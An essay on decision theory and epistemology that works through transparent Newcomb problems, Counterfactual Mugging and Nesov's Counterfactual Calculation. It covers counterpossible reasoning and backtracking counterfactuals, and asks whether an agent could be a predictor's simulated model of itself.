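# Doubting one's own reasoning: when a thought may be true only inside a counterfactual, and where the doubt has to stop

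## Agents that model themselves and are modelled by others

Decision theory studies how an agent, anything that forms beliefs and chooses between actions, ought to choose given what it believes and wants, and epistemology studies when it should trust those beliefs. Both subjects matter when somebody predicts what an agent will do, because the predictor has to ask what the agent would see and think in situations that may never happen. An agent can then hold a belief only because someone is supposing it. It is difficult for the agent to allow for this without losing the reasoning it needs to act.

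An agent faces two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and the agent sees that box B is empty. A predictor, someone who works out what an agent would do and acts on the answer, set out the boxes earlier. The agent knows her rule, which was to put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she concluded that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing box B empty. To decide, she had to model the agent's response to an empty box B. The modelled agent therefore also "sees" an empty box, remembers the same rule and reasons in the same way, before the predictor has decided what to put in the real box. The pseudonymous writer eva_, in *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, calls such a modelled agent a ghost and points out that its choices have real effects. Here, the predictor fills box B if the ghost leaves box A behind.

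An agent that trusts all its own perceptions and thoughts does badly here. It sees that box B is empty, concludes that it can't get the million and takes the $1,000 in box A. The modelled agent reasons the same way, which is why box B is empty. An agent could instead doubt what it sees, because it might exist only inside someone's supposition. But its memory of the rule, its arithmetic and its opinions about predictors come from the same mind, and it is not obvious why it should still trust those. If it rejects all of them, it has no grounds left for leaving box A or for taking it. The forum essay *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* reaches the same limit from another direction. It uses one decision theory to argue for a second that replaces it, and defends this on the ground that "we need to reason from somewhere".

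### Three problems about prediction

The two-box case descends from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state it in *Functional Decision Theory* with a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. After she has gone, the agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

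In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave box A behind on seeing that box B is full. In the opening case, her decision depends instead on how she predicts the agent would respond to seeing box B empty.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a game in which Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed tails, and will never meet Omega again. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while being disposed to refuse has an expected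 value of $0. After tails, paying just loses the agent $100. Omega needs to predict the agent's choice only when the coin has landed heads, so the modelled agent, who "sees" tails, is wrong about the coin.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game that they regard as equivalent but that needs no being with remarkable powers. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at reasoning about Alice, then gives his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws high, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every game. To keep Bob from knowing when her card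 is high, Alice has to hide her low cards too, and lose 25 cents on each when she could have lost nothing by showing it.

### Four ways of choosing

An agent that follows evidential decision theory conditions its beliefs on what it has observed and on each available act in turn, then picks the act with the highest average payoff. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box. In the transparent version, it has already conditioned on seeing that the box is full, so it compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,001,000 for both, and takes both. It refuses Omega for the same reason.

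Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act only by its effects. The contents of box B are already fixed, so if *p* is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either version, and a predictor who can follow this argument will have left box B empty. Paying Omega would gain the agent nothing, so it also refuses to pay, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes.

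Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats a choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks which output would lead to the best results, given that the function may also be computed elsewhere. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarises this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In Newcomb's problem the prediction depends on the same function as the choice, so the agent imagines both changing together and takes one box. The expected payoffs are the same as in evidential decision theory, but a correlation alone would not justify taking one box. Suppose that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The predictor is then not modelling the agent's reasoning, so a blue-eyed agent who follows functional decision theory takes both boxes.

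In the transparent version, such an agent uses the sight of a full box B to identify which of its responses it is choosing, but its calculation still includes the case where the box is empty. Let *q* be its probability of taking both boxes if it saw box B empty. With a 99 per cent predictor, leaving A when box B is full has an expected value of $990,000 + $10*q*, and taking both has an expected value of $10,010 + $990*q*. So the agent leaves the $1,000 in box A even though it can see the million in box B, and by the same rule it pays Omega.

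Updateless decision theory, due to Wei Dai, makes the choice of a whole policy explicit. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do for each input the agent might receive, and the agent follows whichever one looked best before any input came in. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to state their own theory over policies as well, and think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. An updateless agent one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem and pays Omega. In the opening case, again with a 99 per cent predictor, it has four policies to compare:

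| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | Leave A | $990,990 |
| Leave A | Leave A | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Leave A | Take both | $10,990 |

Nearly all the money depends on what the agent does in front of an empty box. Demski and Garrabrant object that the method makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, but a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes.

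When the predictor errs, as it does one time in a hundred, an agent with the best policy sees that box B is empty, still leaves the $1,000, and gets nothing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that advice of this kind is insane. Once the agent can see into the boxes, taking both gets it $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty, and it can no longer be in the other situations it might have faced. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a causal agent, given notice, would bind itself in advance to leave the $1,000, and that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into box B. They also compare the transparent problem to one in which a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will rescue the traveller only if she predicts that she will be paid $1,000 when they reach the city. Many people who would take both boxes would pay the driver.

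Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Much depends on whether success means doing well in the situation one has observed or across all the situations that one's disposition leads to. His argument assumes that the agent is seeing the real boxes. Some defenders of leaving the $1,000 challenge this assumption, arguing that the agent cannot tell whether it is the real agent or a model of it.

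### Supposing what could not be so

A counterfactual supposes a case that differs from the actual one. For example, if the agent had left home an hour earlier, it would have caught the train. Leaving earlier was logically possible. A counterpossible supposes something that logic or arithmetic rules out, such as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159.

An agent with fixed source code meets the second kind when it asks what would follow from another choice. Its code is a function from inputs to acts. If that function returns "leave A" for the input "box B is full", it does so on every correct run, whether the agent or the predictor runs it, just as every working calculator gives 7336 for the sum above. Asking "What if this same function returned *take both*?" therefore means asking what would follow from a false mathematical statement. Causal decision theory avoids this by changing the physical act but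 not the function, but the agent then has to imagine that an excellent predictor is wrong in this particular case. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't help an agent that already knows its own act. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act, and Demski and Garrabrant note that this is 0/0 for an act the agent is certain not to take.

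Yudkowsky and Soares consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, and they find that this runs into the same problem. The predictor is predicting the function the agent actually has. To keep her prediction consistent with the imagined choice, the agent must suppose that she predicts as if the actual function behaved like the other one. Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary contingent claim. He sees no good reason to hold fixed the agent's certainty about which theory it follows.

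He has three worries about the impossible supposition that the function returned "take both". First, mathematicians accept whatever follows from an assumption, and everything follows from a false mathematical statement, so box B would have been both empty and full. Second, the agent's revised probabilities would be incoherent, since it would presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic refutes. Third, nobody has said what else stays fixed, for instance whether the function keeps its actual outputs on other problems.

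Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They say that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison is much more helpful for an agent that has not yet worked out its own output than for one that has, because a mathematician who has a proof of the conjecture no longer has an open question to reason about. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that there is not yet a full theory of such suppositions.

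If the predictor is perfect, some of the agent's observations can be impossible too. In a comment collected in *All of eva_'s Comments + Replies*, eva_ lists three claims about threats: people don't threaten those who ignore threats, I ignore threats, and I have just received a threat. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. The opening case contains the same kind of contradiction if the agent would leave box A on seeing box B empty, because a perfect predictor would then have filled box B. eva_ concludes that what an agent does inside an impossible situation "isn't well defined". That seems too strong for an agent that is a program. The predictor can give the program the input "box B is empty" and read off a definite answer, whether or not the agent could ever receive that input in the real room. If the predictor is fallible, the contradiction disappears, because it may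 have left the box empty by mistake.

### What a suspicious agent might be asking

An agent cannot settle these matters by examining itself completely. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a fully detailed self-model, an agent's representation of itself and of what it will conclude and do, would have to be as big as the whole agent. So the agent trusts much of its own working without checking it. It relies on modules, parts of itself that supply results to the rest of its reasoning. For example, it gets "box B is empty" from a sense, the predictor's rule from memory, and $990,990 from a mental calculation. Usually the agent has no record of how the module produced the result.

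A counterfactual artefact is a belief or perception that an agent has only because someone is supposing a non-actual case. One example is the modelled agent's sight of the empty box when the predictor works out what the agent would do. The agent can also do the supposing itself, when it asks its self-model what it would conclude on seeing the box empty. An artefact can turn out to be true. If the modelled agent takes both boxes, the predictor leaves box B empty, so comparing the belief with the facts afterwards would not expose it as an artefact.

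An agent that doubts a thought may be asking whether its input is true, whether it is the actual agent, or whether a step of its reasoning is sound. The answers vary independently. A trick of the light can make a full box look empty to an agent that reasons well and that nobody is modelling. A modelled agent can reason correctly from the supposition that it sees an empty box. An actual agent that sees the box correctly can still get 0.99 × $1,000,000 wrong by a factor of ten.

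Doubt about the box is therefore not enough reason to doubt the multiplication. The agent would also need to think that whoever supplied the input might have corrupted the calculation. A predictor who wants to be right has reason to avoid that, because if her model multiplies worse than the agent does, she may predict the wrong act (though a very crude model may leave out the multiplication and record only a conclusion). The two doubts are no longer separate when the supposed fact is itself the result of a calculation, because a false input and a faulty calculation can then be the same thing. This can happen with a logical coin, which is a mathematical fact, such as the parity of a distant digit of pi, that serves as a coin toss while the agent does not know it.

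## What a calculator's answer shows about a case where it answered differently

In 2011, two years after Counterfactual Mugging, Vladimir Nesov posed a puzzle called Counterfactual Calculation, in which the doubtful input is the result of a calculation. An agent is taking a test that includes the question "Is Q an even number?", where Q stands for a formula that works out to a natural number. The formula is too complicated for the agent to evaluate unaided, and it has no reason to expect even rather than odd. The agent has an old calculator that displays the right parity 99 per cent of the time. The errors are random, so typing in the same formula on the same occasion could have produced either display. The agent types it in, sees "even", and writes "even" on the test sheet.

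Omega then appears and describes the counterfactual in which the calculator displayed "odd". It asks the agent what answer Omega should write on the test sheet in that counterfactual, ignoring whatever the agent's counterpart would have written.

Q is the same formula in both cases, so it has the same parity in both. The agent is 99 per cent sure that Q is even, which favours "even". But the agent believes this only because its calculator displayed "even". Its counterpart, whose equally good calculator displays "odd", would be 99 per cent sure that Q is odd.

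One reader asked how the puzzle differs from a version in which a scanner reports how a coin landed in a sealed box. An important difference is that the coin could have landed either way. Among all the possible shakes of the box after which a 99 per cent reliable scanner reports tails, the coin is tails up 99 times in 100. But if Q is even, it is even in every possible case, so every display of "odd" is an error.

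### Four ways to work out the answer

The answer depends on what the agent assumes about Omega and the counterfactual. In this table, a "world" is one way the calculator's run could have gone, and the middle columns give the weight of the cases in which each answer would be correct.

| Assumption | Weight for "even" | Weight for "odd" | What to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's belief carries over to a single other sheet | 0.99 | 0.01 | "Even" |
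| Omega visits one world at random and fills in every sheet with the other display | 0.99 × 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.99 | Either |
| The agent chooses from its prior, and Omega applies the choice wherever the display is "odd" | 0.5 × 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.99 | "Odd" |
| Something outside the calculator changed the display | 0.99 | 0.01 | "Even" |

The first calculation treats the parity of Q as something the agent has found out and can use anywhere. If Q is probably even, the calculator in the counterfactual has probably made an error, and Omega should correct it. This assumes that Omega's question is not evidence about Q. A reader defended the assumption with the example of a bag containing a red ball and a blue ball. Someone draws one without looking, then imagines having drawn the red one. The chance that they are holding the blue ball is still one half, because imagining a result is not evidence that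 it happened.

The second calculation also starts from the 99 per cent belief, but it takes into account how many sheets the choice affects. If Q is even, only 1 per cent of worlds have an "odd" display, so writing "even" corrects only those sheets. If Q is odd, 99 per cent of worlds have an "odd" display, and writing "even" makes all of those sheets wrong. The 99 per cent chance of correcting 1 per cent of sheets exactly balances the 1 per cent chance of spoiling 99 per cent of them, at 0.0099 each. The two answers still differ in risk. If Omega writes "even", every sheet reads "even", so there is a 99 per cent chance that all of them are right and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are wrong. If Omega writes "odd", each sheet matches its own calculator, and 99 per cent of sheets are right whether Q is even or odd. One commenter preferred "odd" for this reason.

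Updateless choice leads to the third calculation. Before typing in the formula, the agent thinks Q is equally likely to be even or odd. The probability that Q is odd and the display is right is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the probability that Q is even and the display wrongly shows "odd" is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. A rule of writing "odd" in cases where the display shows "odd" is therefore 99 times as likely to give a correct sheet as a rule of writing "even".

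This result depends both on the agent setting aside what it saw and on Omega applying the agent's answer in every world with an "odd" display. Suppose Omega instead visits one world at random, as in the second calculation. The visit lands on an "even" display with probability 0.99 if Q is even and 0.01 if Q is odd. Starting from the prior, the weights are then 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 for "even" and 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 for "odd", so the two answers tie again.

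The last calculation uses a method developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) sets out in three steps. The agent first uses the actual evidence to update its beliefs about the background conditions. It then replaces the causal law for the thing it wants to vary with a fixed value, and finally works out what follows. Here, the actual display makes Q 99 per cent likely to be even. The agent next removes the rule that links the display to Q and sets the display to "odd". Parity is not an effect of the display, so Q remains 99 per cent likely to be even. This is the same number as in the first calculation, but the agent now supposes that something overrode the calculator, not that the calculator made an error.

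### Which counterfactual Omega is describing

Nesov's wording partly supports more than one of these readings. He says that the counterfactual differs only in the calculator's display and what follows from it, which suggests that Q and everything else before the display should stay the same. He also says that the counterfactual includes all the possible worlds that fit the description, which suggests considering all the worlds with an "odd" display and asking what is usually true in them.

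One commenter asked where the counterfactual departs from the actual world. If Omega only alters the display, the agent should say "even". If Omega repairs a fault inside the calculator, the agent should say "odd", because a repair can turn an "even" display into an "odd" one only if Q is odd. The agent has the same evidence about Q in both cases, but the answer changes because the display changes for a different reason.

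Pearl's method keeps the background conditions and breaks a law. What philosophers call backtracking keeps the laws and lets the background conditions differ. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give a formal account of backtracking and illustrate the contrast with three quantities. X equals a background value, Y equals X plus a second background value, and Z equals X plus Y plus a third. Someone observes that X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2, so the background values must be 1, 1 and −1. They then ask what Z would have been if Y had been 3. Pearl's method leaves X at 1, so Z is 3. With backtracking, the change in Y has to come from the background values. If the second rose to 2, Z is again 3. But if the first rose to 2, Z is 4, and if both rose to 1.5, Z is 3.5.

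The relevant background facts are the parity of Q and whether the calculator makes an error on this run. The agent can explain an "odd" display by keeping the parity and changing whether there was an error. Q then remains 99 per cent likely to be even. If the agent instead keeps its opinion about the error and changes the parity, Q becomes 99 per cent likely to be odd. Von Kügelgen and colleagues favour small changes to the background, but which change is smaller depends on how changes are measured. A measure based on the agent's initial odds favours changing Q's parity, because the agent thought both parities equally likely, while an error has a one-in-a-hundred chance. But Q is a mathematical formula, so changing its parity means supposing something impossible.

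*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives an example of how much can depend on this choice. Two people throw rocks at a bottle, and only the first person's rock hits and shatters it. If the closest case in which the second person does not throw is one in which neither throws, then the bottle survives in that case, and the second throw counts as a cause of the shattering even though that rock never touched the bottle. Someone who treats the closest "odd" display as one that came from an odd Q also changes a background condition along with the event they meant to vary.

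Von Kügelgen and colleagues report that psychologists have found that people switch between the two kinds of counterfactual depending on context. Some of the disagreement about Nesov's puzzle is therefore probably about what Omega is describing. Readers also disagree about the evidence. Several reasoned that the counterpart's calculator is as good as the agent's, so an "odd" display should count for as much in the counterfactual as "even" does in the actual case.

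If the agent actually had two such calculators and they disagreed, the weights would be 0.99 × 0.01 for an even Q and 0.01 × 0.99 for an odd one, so the agent should go back to thinking the parities equally likely. Omega's counterfactual doesn't provide a second reading of this kind, because Omega picked the case for its different display, while a second calculator could have agreed with the first. Cases with a different display exist whether Q is even or odd, so hearing about one gives the agent no evidence about Q. The agent might learn something if it knew how often Omega makes such visits and under what conditions, and several commenters wanted to know Omega's rule before answering.

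Another argument for "odd" uses symmetry, but it assumes a link between the two sheets that need not hold. The argument is that if the agent's decision procedure treats the two displays alike, then writing "even" on the counterpart's sheet goes with writing "odd" on the agent's own sheet in the actual case, so the agent should choose "odd" for the counterpart to get its own sheet right. An agent can instead consistently follow the rule "write what my own calculator shows, on my sheet and on any other that Omega offers me". This rule also treats "even" and "odd" alike, and under it Omega writes "even" on the counterpart's sheet.

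### Whether a proof carries over

Nesov uses the puzzle to contrast observational knowledge, which comes from looking at something such as a calculator display, with logical knowledge, which comes from thinking. He asks why the agent can rely on the display when it fills in its own sheet, but seemingly not when it decides what to write on the sheet in the case where the calculator answered differently. He also asks whether some of what we regard as logical knowledge might fail in the same way. On an updateless analysis, even after seeing the display, the agent knows the parity of Q only in the sense that it should bet a certain way. Nesov finds this incomplete, because a person who has read the display has, in an obvious sense, learned the result.

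In the actual case of Nesov's variant, Counterfactual Proof, the agent works out the parity of Q by a process that goes wrong only once in a trillion times. Its counterpart in the counterfactual has only an old calculator, which is wrong one time in ten and displays the opposite answer. Nesov says that an updateless agent must still trust the calculator over its proof when choosing for the counterfactual, because even a proof leaves some chance of error. He takes this to suggest that knowledge applies only to the event that produced it, where an event is a set of possible worlds.

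Suppose the agent's process gave "even". If the agent chooses from the prior, the weight for writing "odd" on the other sheet is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the weight for "even" is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so it favors "odd" by nine to one. The process's one-in-a-trillion error rate isn't used in this calculation, and the result would be the same if the process were wrong one time in ten. The agent therefore defers to the calculator because it has set aside the outcome of its own process, however good that process is, and not because proofs are slightly fallible.

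If Omega visits one world at random, the proof matters a great deal. The weight for "even" is almost exactly 1 × 0.1 and the weight for "odd" is 0.000000000001 × 0.9, so "even" is ahead by more than a hundred billion to one. The original puzzle produced a tie under this rule only because the agent and its counterpart had equally reliable calculators.

Nesov's result requires Omega to apply the answer that the agent would give after proving that Q is even, including when Q is odd and the agent would almost never find such a proof. Omega could work out how the agent would respond to an apparent proof. But if the proof process were infallible, an agent with an odd Q could never prove that Q is even, so Omega would have to use a response to an impossible situation. An agent that knows Omega will use only answers that agents actually give can rely on its proof. The agent is equally confident in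 its proof in both setups, but they differ in whether its response also affects cases in which the proof would be wrong.

The updateless recommendation is odd here. The agent is nearly certain that Q is even, yet it tells Omega to write "odd" on a sheet that asks only whether Q is even. It does this for the sake of cases in which Q is odd, which it believes are almost certainly impossible. A defender can say that the agent would have wanted this policy before it found the proof, and that paying Omega after the coin lands tails is a similar sacrifice. But in Counterfactual Mugging the coin really could have landed heads. The same difficulty arises for an agent that computes a digit of pi for itself before Omega asks it to honour a bet on that digit.

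A commenter pointed out another difference between logical and physical dependence. Q influences the calculator's display but not the reverse, so Pearl's method leaves Q unchanged when the agent varies the display. The case is different if the calculator is replaced by a second formula R, about as complicated as Q, from a class of pairs whose values usually match. Neither formula causes the other, so an agent who supposes that R had come out differently has no causal link to cut. The commenter thought the agent should learn something about Q from this supposition. Pearl's method can't settle the question until somebody specifies how one mathematical fact depends on another. The steps of a proof also depend on one another without a causal link.

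### A step in one's head

It may seem that a proof should carry over to the case where the calculator answered differently, because the agent has followed the proof but has only read the calculator's display. Philosophers of mathematics have debated a similar difference over the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by reducing it to 1,834 cases and having a computer check them. No one can survey all the steps. Thomas Tymoczko argued that knowledge of the theorem therefore depends on the empirical premise that carefully written programs are reliable, just as a temperature reading depends on the reliability of the thermometer.

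Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, reject this view, following the philosopher Tyler Burge. Their argument starts from memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof recalls having proved a lemma earlier and carries on. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, not on an experiment on her brain or a premise that her memory is reliable. Burge calls this role of memory "purely preservative". By his definition, which Malmgren quotes in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, such a process keeps a thought available without adding to its justification. Duede and Davey think Appel and Haken's program played a similar role, because it carried out steps that Appel and Haken understood and could have taken themselves. They don't extend this to a program whose workings its users can't follow, such as a neural network trained on examples to classify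 maps. Its answers, however reliable, would give only inductive support.

On this view, Nesov's calculator might count as either reasoning or an instrument. If the agent understands how the calculator finds the parity, the calculator is doing the agent's reasoning. Otherwise its display is closer to a thermometer reading. People also vary in how well they understand their own reasoning. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper can explain each line, but someone who feels sure at a glance that a formula must come out even may be unable to say why. That person understands the hunch less well than they would understand a simple calculator. The distinction between reasoning and instrument readings therefore does not match the distinction between what happens inside and outside the head.

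A blunter view is that all thinking is observation of one's own brain. Someone who works out in their head that one apple and one apple make two apples learns what they could have learned by watching another brain do the same. One reader of Nesov's puzzle similarly said that people only ever observe their own reasoning or calculators' outputs, and that observational and logical knowledge are limiting cases of one thing. This seems too simple as an account of justification, since the mathematician's reason for accepting her theorem is the argument, not a fact about her brain. It is more plausible as an account of error. A review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding* notes that he allows that a belief can have an a priori warrant, one that comes from reflection or understanding, and still be fallible and open to correction by experience.

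If the agent uses mental arithmetic instead of the calculator, is also right 99 per cent of the time, and Omega asks about the case in which the agent arrived at "odd", the first three calculations come out the same as before. The fourth does too, if something outside the agent changed the result of the mental step. So when the agent is working out what to write, a mental step does not differ in kind from a calculator reading.

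An agent can assess a calculator from the outside more easily than it can assess its own reasoning. When it doubts the display, it uses its own arithmetic to decide how much the doubt matters. One commenter imagined a person who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 but allows a tiny chance that they are being deceived. Omega tells this person that in an alternate reality they believe, just as firmly, that 2 + 2 = 3. The commenter advised asking what rule Omega used to select the alternate reality, as with the calculator. That is sensible, but the person then has to work out what the rule implies by counting cases and adding up their weights, so any doubt about their addition also applies to the answer.

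Nesov's claim that knowledge applies only to the event that produced it runs into the same limit if it covers everything an agent knows. To reach "odd" from the prior, the agent has to multiply 0.5 by 0.99. This requires it to trust its multiplication and to believe that the calculator is right 99 per cent of the time, which it learned on some particular occasion. If those beliefs don't carry over either, the agent has no more reason to answer "odd" than "even". In a narrower version of the claim, the agent avoids this problem by setting aside only the beliefs it would not have held if the display had been different. The agent and its counterpart both knew how reliable the calculator was before typing in the formula, so both can use that knowledge.

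This works well when the supposed change is to a display, because it is clear which beliefs came from the display. A slip in mental arithmetic is harder to isolate. If the agent misread a single digit, it can trust the rest of its working. But it may instead have a faulty method of multiplying, which it would use again to calculate how likely the slip was.

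## Whether you could be the predictor's model of you

An agent that misreads a digit can still be right about where it is and what it is looking at. In *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, eva_ argues that an agent facing a good predictor may be wrong about that too, because it may be the modelled agent. Her argument has four premises:

1. An accurate predictor runs something that takes in the agent's inputs and draws the agent's conclusions from them.
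2. Whatever the agent cites to show that it is the original, the modelled agent cites too.
3. Evidence that both of them have cannot tell either one which it is.
4. The modelled agent's choice changes what really happens, and the agent cares about what really happens.

If these are true, the agent should give some weight to the possibility that it is the modelled agent when it chooses. It can do this within causal decision theory, because a modelled agent's choice has ordinary effects. eva_ prefers this approach to functional decision theory because the agent doesn't have to suppose that a fixed function returned something it doesn't return. She writes that "it may be easier to believe you don't exist" than to make sense of such suppositions.

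eva_ tests the second premise on the evidence people are likely to offer. Someone might argue that their experience is far more detailed than anyone would bother to simulate. She answers that a simple model could include a check for detail that its programmer has hard-coded to return "true". The modelled agent would run the check and conclude that it was surrounded by detail, although the model contained none.

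Knowing a secret password, such as "potato", doesn't show someone that they are the original, even if they never act in a way that reveals it. The person in the predictor's model can have a different password and be just as confident in it. The predictor doesn't need to know the real word, because the reasoning from "I know the password" to "I am real", and from there to cheating the predictor, is the same for any word. If the person's behaviour did depend on the word, the predictor would only have to estimate which words such a person tends to pick. Someone else might say that the predictor doesn't understand how they think. eva_ replies that she imagines people who believe this about her, that many of them betray her in her imagination, and that she therefore trusts the real ones less.

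She concludes that no valid argument can show an agent that it is the original. She counts an argument as valid only if it leads to the truth, or at least shifts probabilities towards it on average. Her conclusion follows if the modelled agent makes every argument that the original makes. But a possibility isn't likely just because an agent can't rule it out. A person alone on a beach can't disprove that somebody is modelling them, but has no particular reason to think so. An agent does have a reason if it knows that Omega has predicted its behaviour, and it then needs to know how strong that reason is.

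### How probable it has to be

Suppose that an agent in Counterfactual Mugging sees tails and has credence *q*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that it is the modelled agent. If it is, paying causes Omega to give the actual agent $10,000. If it isn't, paying loses $100. Paying is therefore better when

10,000*q* > 100(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

The set-up supports a much higher value of *q*. One actual agent sees tails if the coin landed tails, and Omega runs one modelled agent that "sees" tails if it landed heads. Since the coin is fair, *q* is one half, and paying is worth $4,950, the same as the disposition to pay was worth before the toss.

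*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites versions of the idea that you could be the predictor's model, going back to 2005, and applies it to Newcomb's problem. A modelled agent that takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B, while an actual agent that takes one box gives up $1,000. If you give each possibility a credence of one half, one-boxing has an expected advantage of $499,500. It has the higher expected value whenever your credence in being the model is above 1 in 1,001.

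The agent's credence that it is the model is harder to settle when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time because she tosses a coin first. On heads she fills box B at random. On tails she runs a model of the agent, and fills the box if the model takes one box. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, first as a model and then for real. Some philosophers hold that the agent should still think heads and tails equally likely, which gives it a one in four chance of being the model. Others give each of the three possible choices equal weight, which makes the chance one in three.

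At the usual stakes, an agent with either credence would take one box. If box A held $400,000, the best policy in advance would still be to leave it, for an average of $750,000 against $650,000. An agent with a credence of one in three that it is the model would also leave it, because a third of $1,000,000 is more than two thirds of $400,000. An agent with a credence of one in four would compare $250,000 with $300,000 and take both boxes. So a causal calculation matches the policy the agent would have chosen beforehand only if the agent counts in the way that gives one in three.

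eva_ goes further and claims that it doesn't matter how real the modelled agent is, as long as it isn't completely unreal. A very faint model, she says, has "correspondingly enormous leverage". If *q* is an ordinary credence, this is wrong. At *q* = 0.001, paying gains an expected $10 and costs an expected $99.90, so the agent should refuse. The prize stays at $10,000 however faint the model is.

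Her claim does hold for a different calculation, the one in her worked example. There she gives each side of the coin toss a weight of one half and compares the $100 with the $10,000, so the faintness of the model doesn't affect the result. This is a reasonable way to assess a policy, but it is the updateless calculation again, and an agent that uses it doesn't need to wonder where it is.

Whether Omega's payment depends on a model at all does matter. Suppose that after heads Omega consults a model with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores how the agent would choose. Being disposed to pay is then worth 0.5 × *r* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is positive when *r* is above 1 per cent. Counting agents gives the same answer. For every actual agent that sees tails there are on average *r* modelled ones, so *q* is *r*/(1 + *r*), which passes 1/101 exactly when *r* passes 1/100. Elsewhere in the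 essay, eva_ allows for this by saying that an agent unsure how much its model controls should expect correspondingly uncertain rewards.

### Predictors that model nobody

A predictor might never work through the agent's reasoning. She could read the agent's genes or look up what a thousand similar people chose. Her records would then contain no modelled agent who sees an empty box or remembers a rule, so the actual agent could not be one. Cooper and colleagues note that if the prediction is based on the agent's DNA at birth, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes from any point in the agent's life.

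They also suggest, in reply, that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, whatever goes on inside, and so with the prediction itself. This is hard to accept literally, since a slip of paper with "one box" written on it can match the agent's behaviour without having any beliefs about where it is.

In their example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each have to decide whether to betray the other. Theodora will wake and decide twice, forgetting the first time. Dorothea believes that if she stays loyal with probability *p*, Theodora will stay loyal on each waking with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora would behave this way if, on each waking, she ran three models of Dorothea, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore count six modelled selves (three per waking) and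 one actual self, and give herself a 1/7 chance of being the actual Dorothea.

With these credences, causal decision theory permits the policy that Dorothea would have chosen in advance. But Theodora isn't running any models, so a credence of 6/7 in being one of six such models seems chosen to get the right answer rather than supported by Dorothea's evidence. Also, in some cases where a small change in the agent's policy can abruptly change the predictor's behaviour, no reasonable set of credences always allows an agent using causal decision theory to follow the best policy.

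Many crude models fall between a full simulation and a table of statistics. A commenter on *Decision Theory but also Ghosts* was confident that rocks, calculators and the early chatbot ELIZA contain no ghosts, but worried about "wispy" ghosts. The commenter wondered whether two chimps fighting over a banana contain a faint model of two governments at war, since the chimps reason a little like the governments. eva_ points out that her own mental models of other people are very crude, and that these imagined people don't notice anything that would reveal they are imagined.

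That is true, but a model that only returns "true" when asked about detail isn't noticing or failing to notice anything. A person working through the four premises is doing something that such a model isn't. The objection therefore works if the predictor relies on statistics or a bare record of conclusions, but it fails if the problem specifies a detailed simulation, as some versions do. If the agent doesn't know which kind of predictor it faces, it can include that uncertainty in *r*, which only has to exceed 1 per cent in the mugging.

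### Being sure that one is conscious

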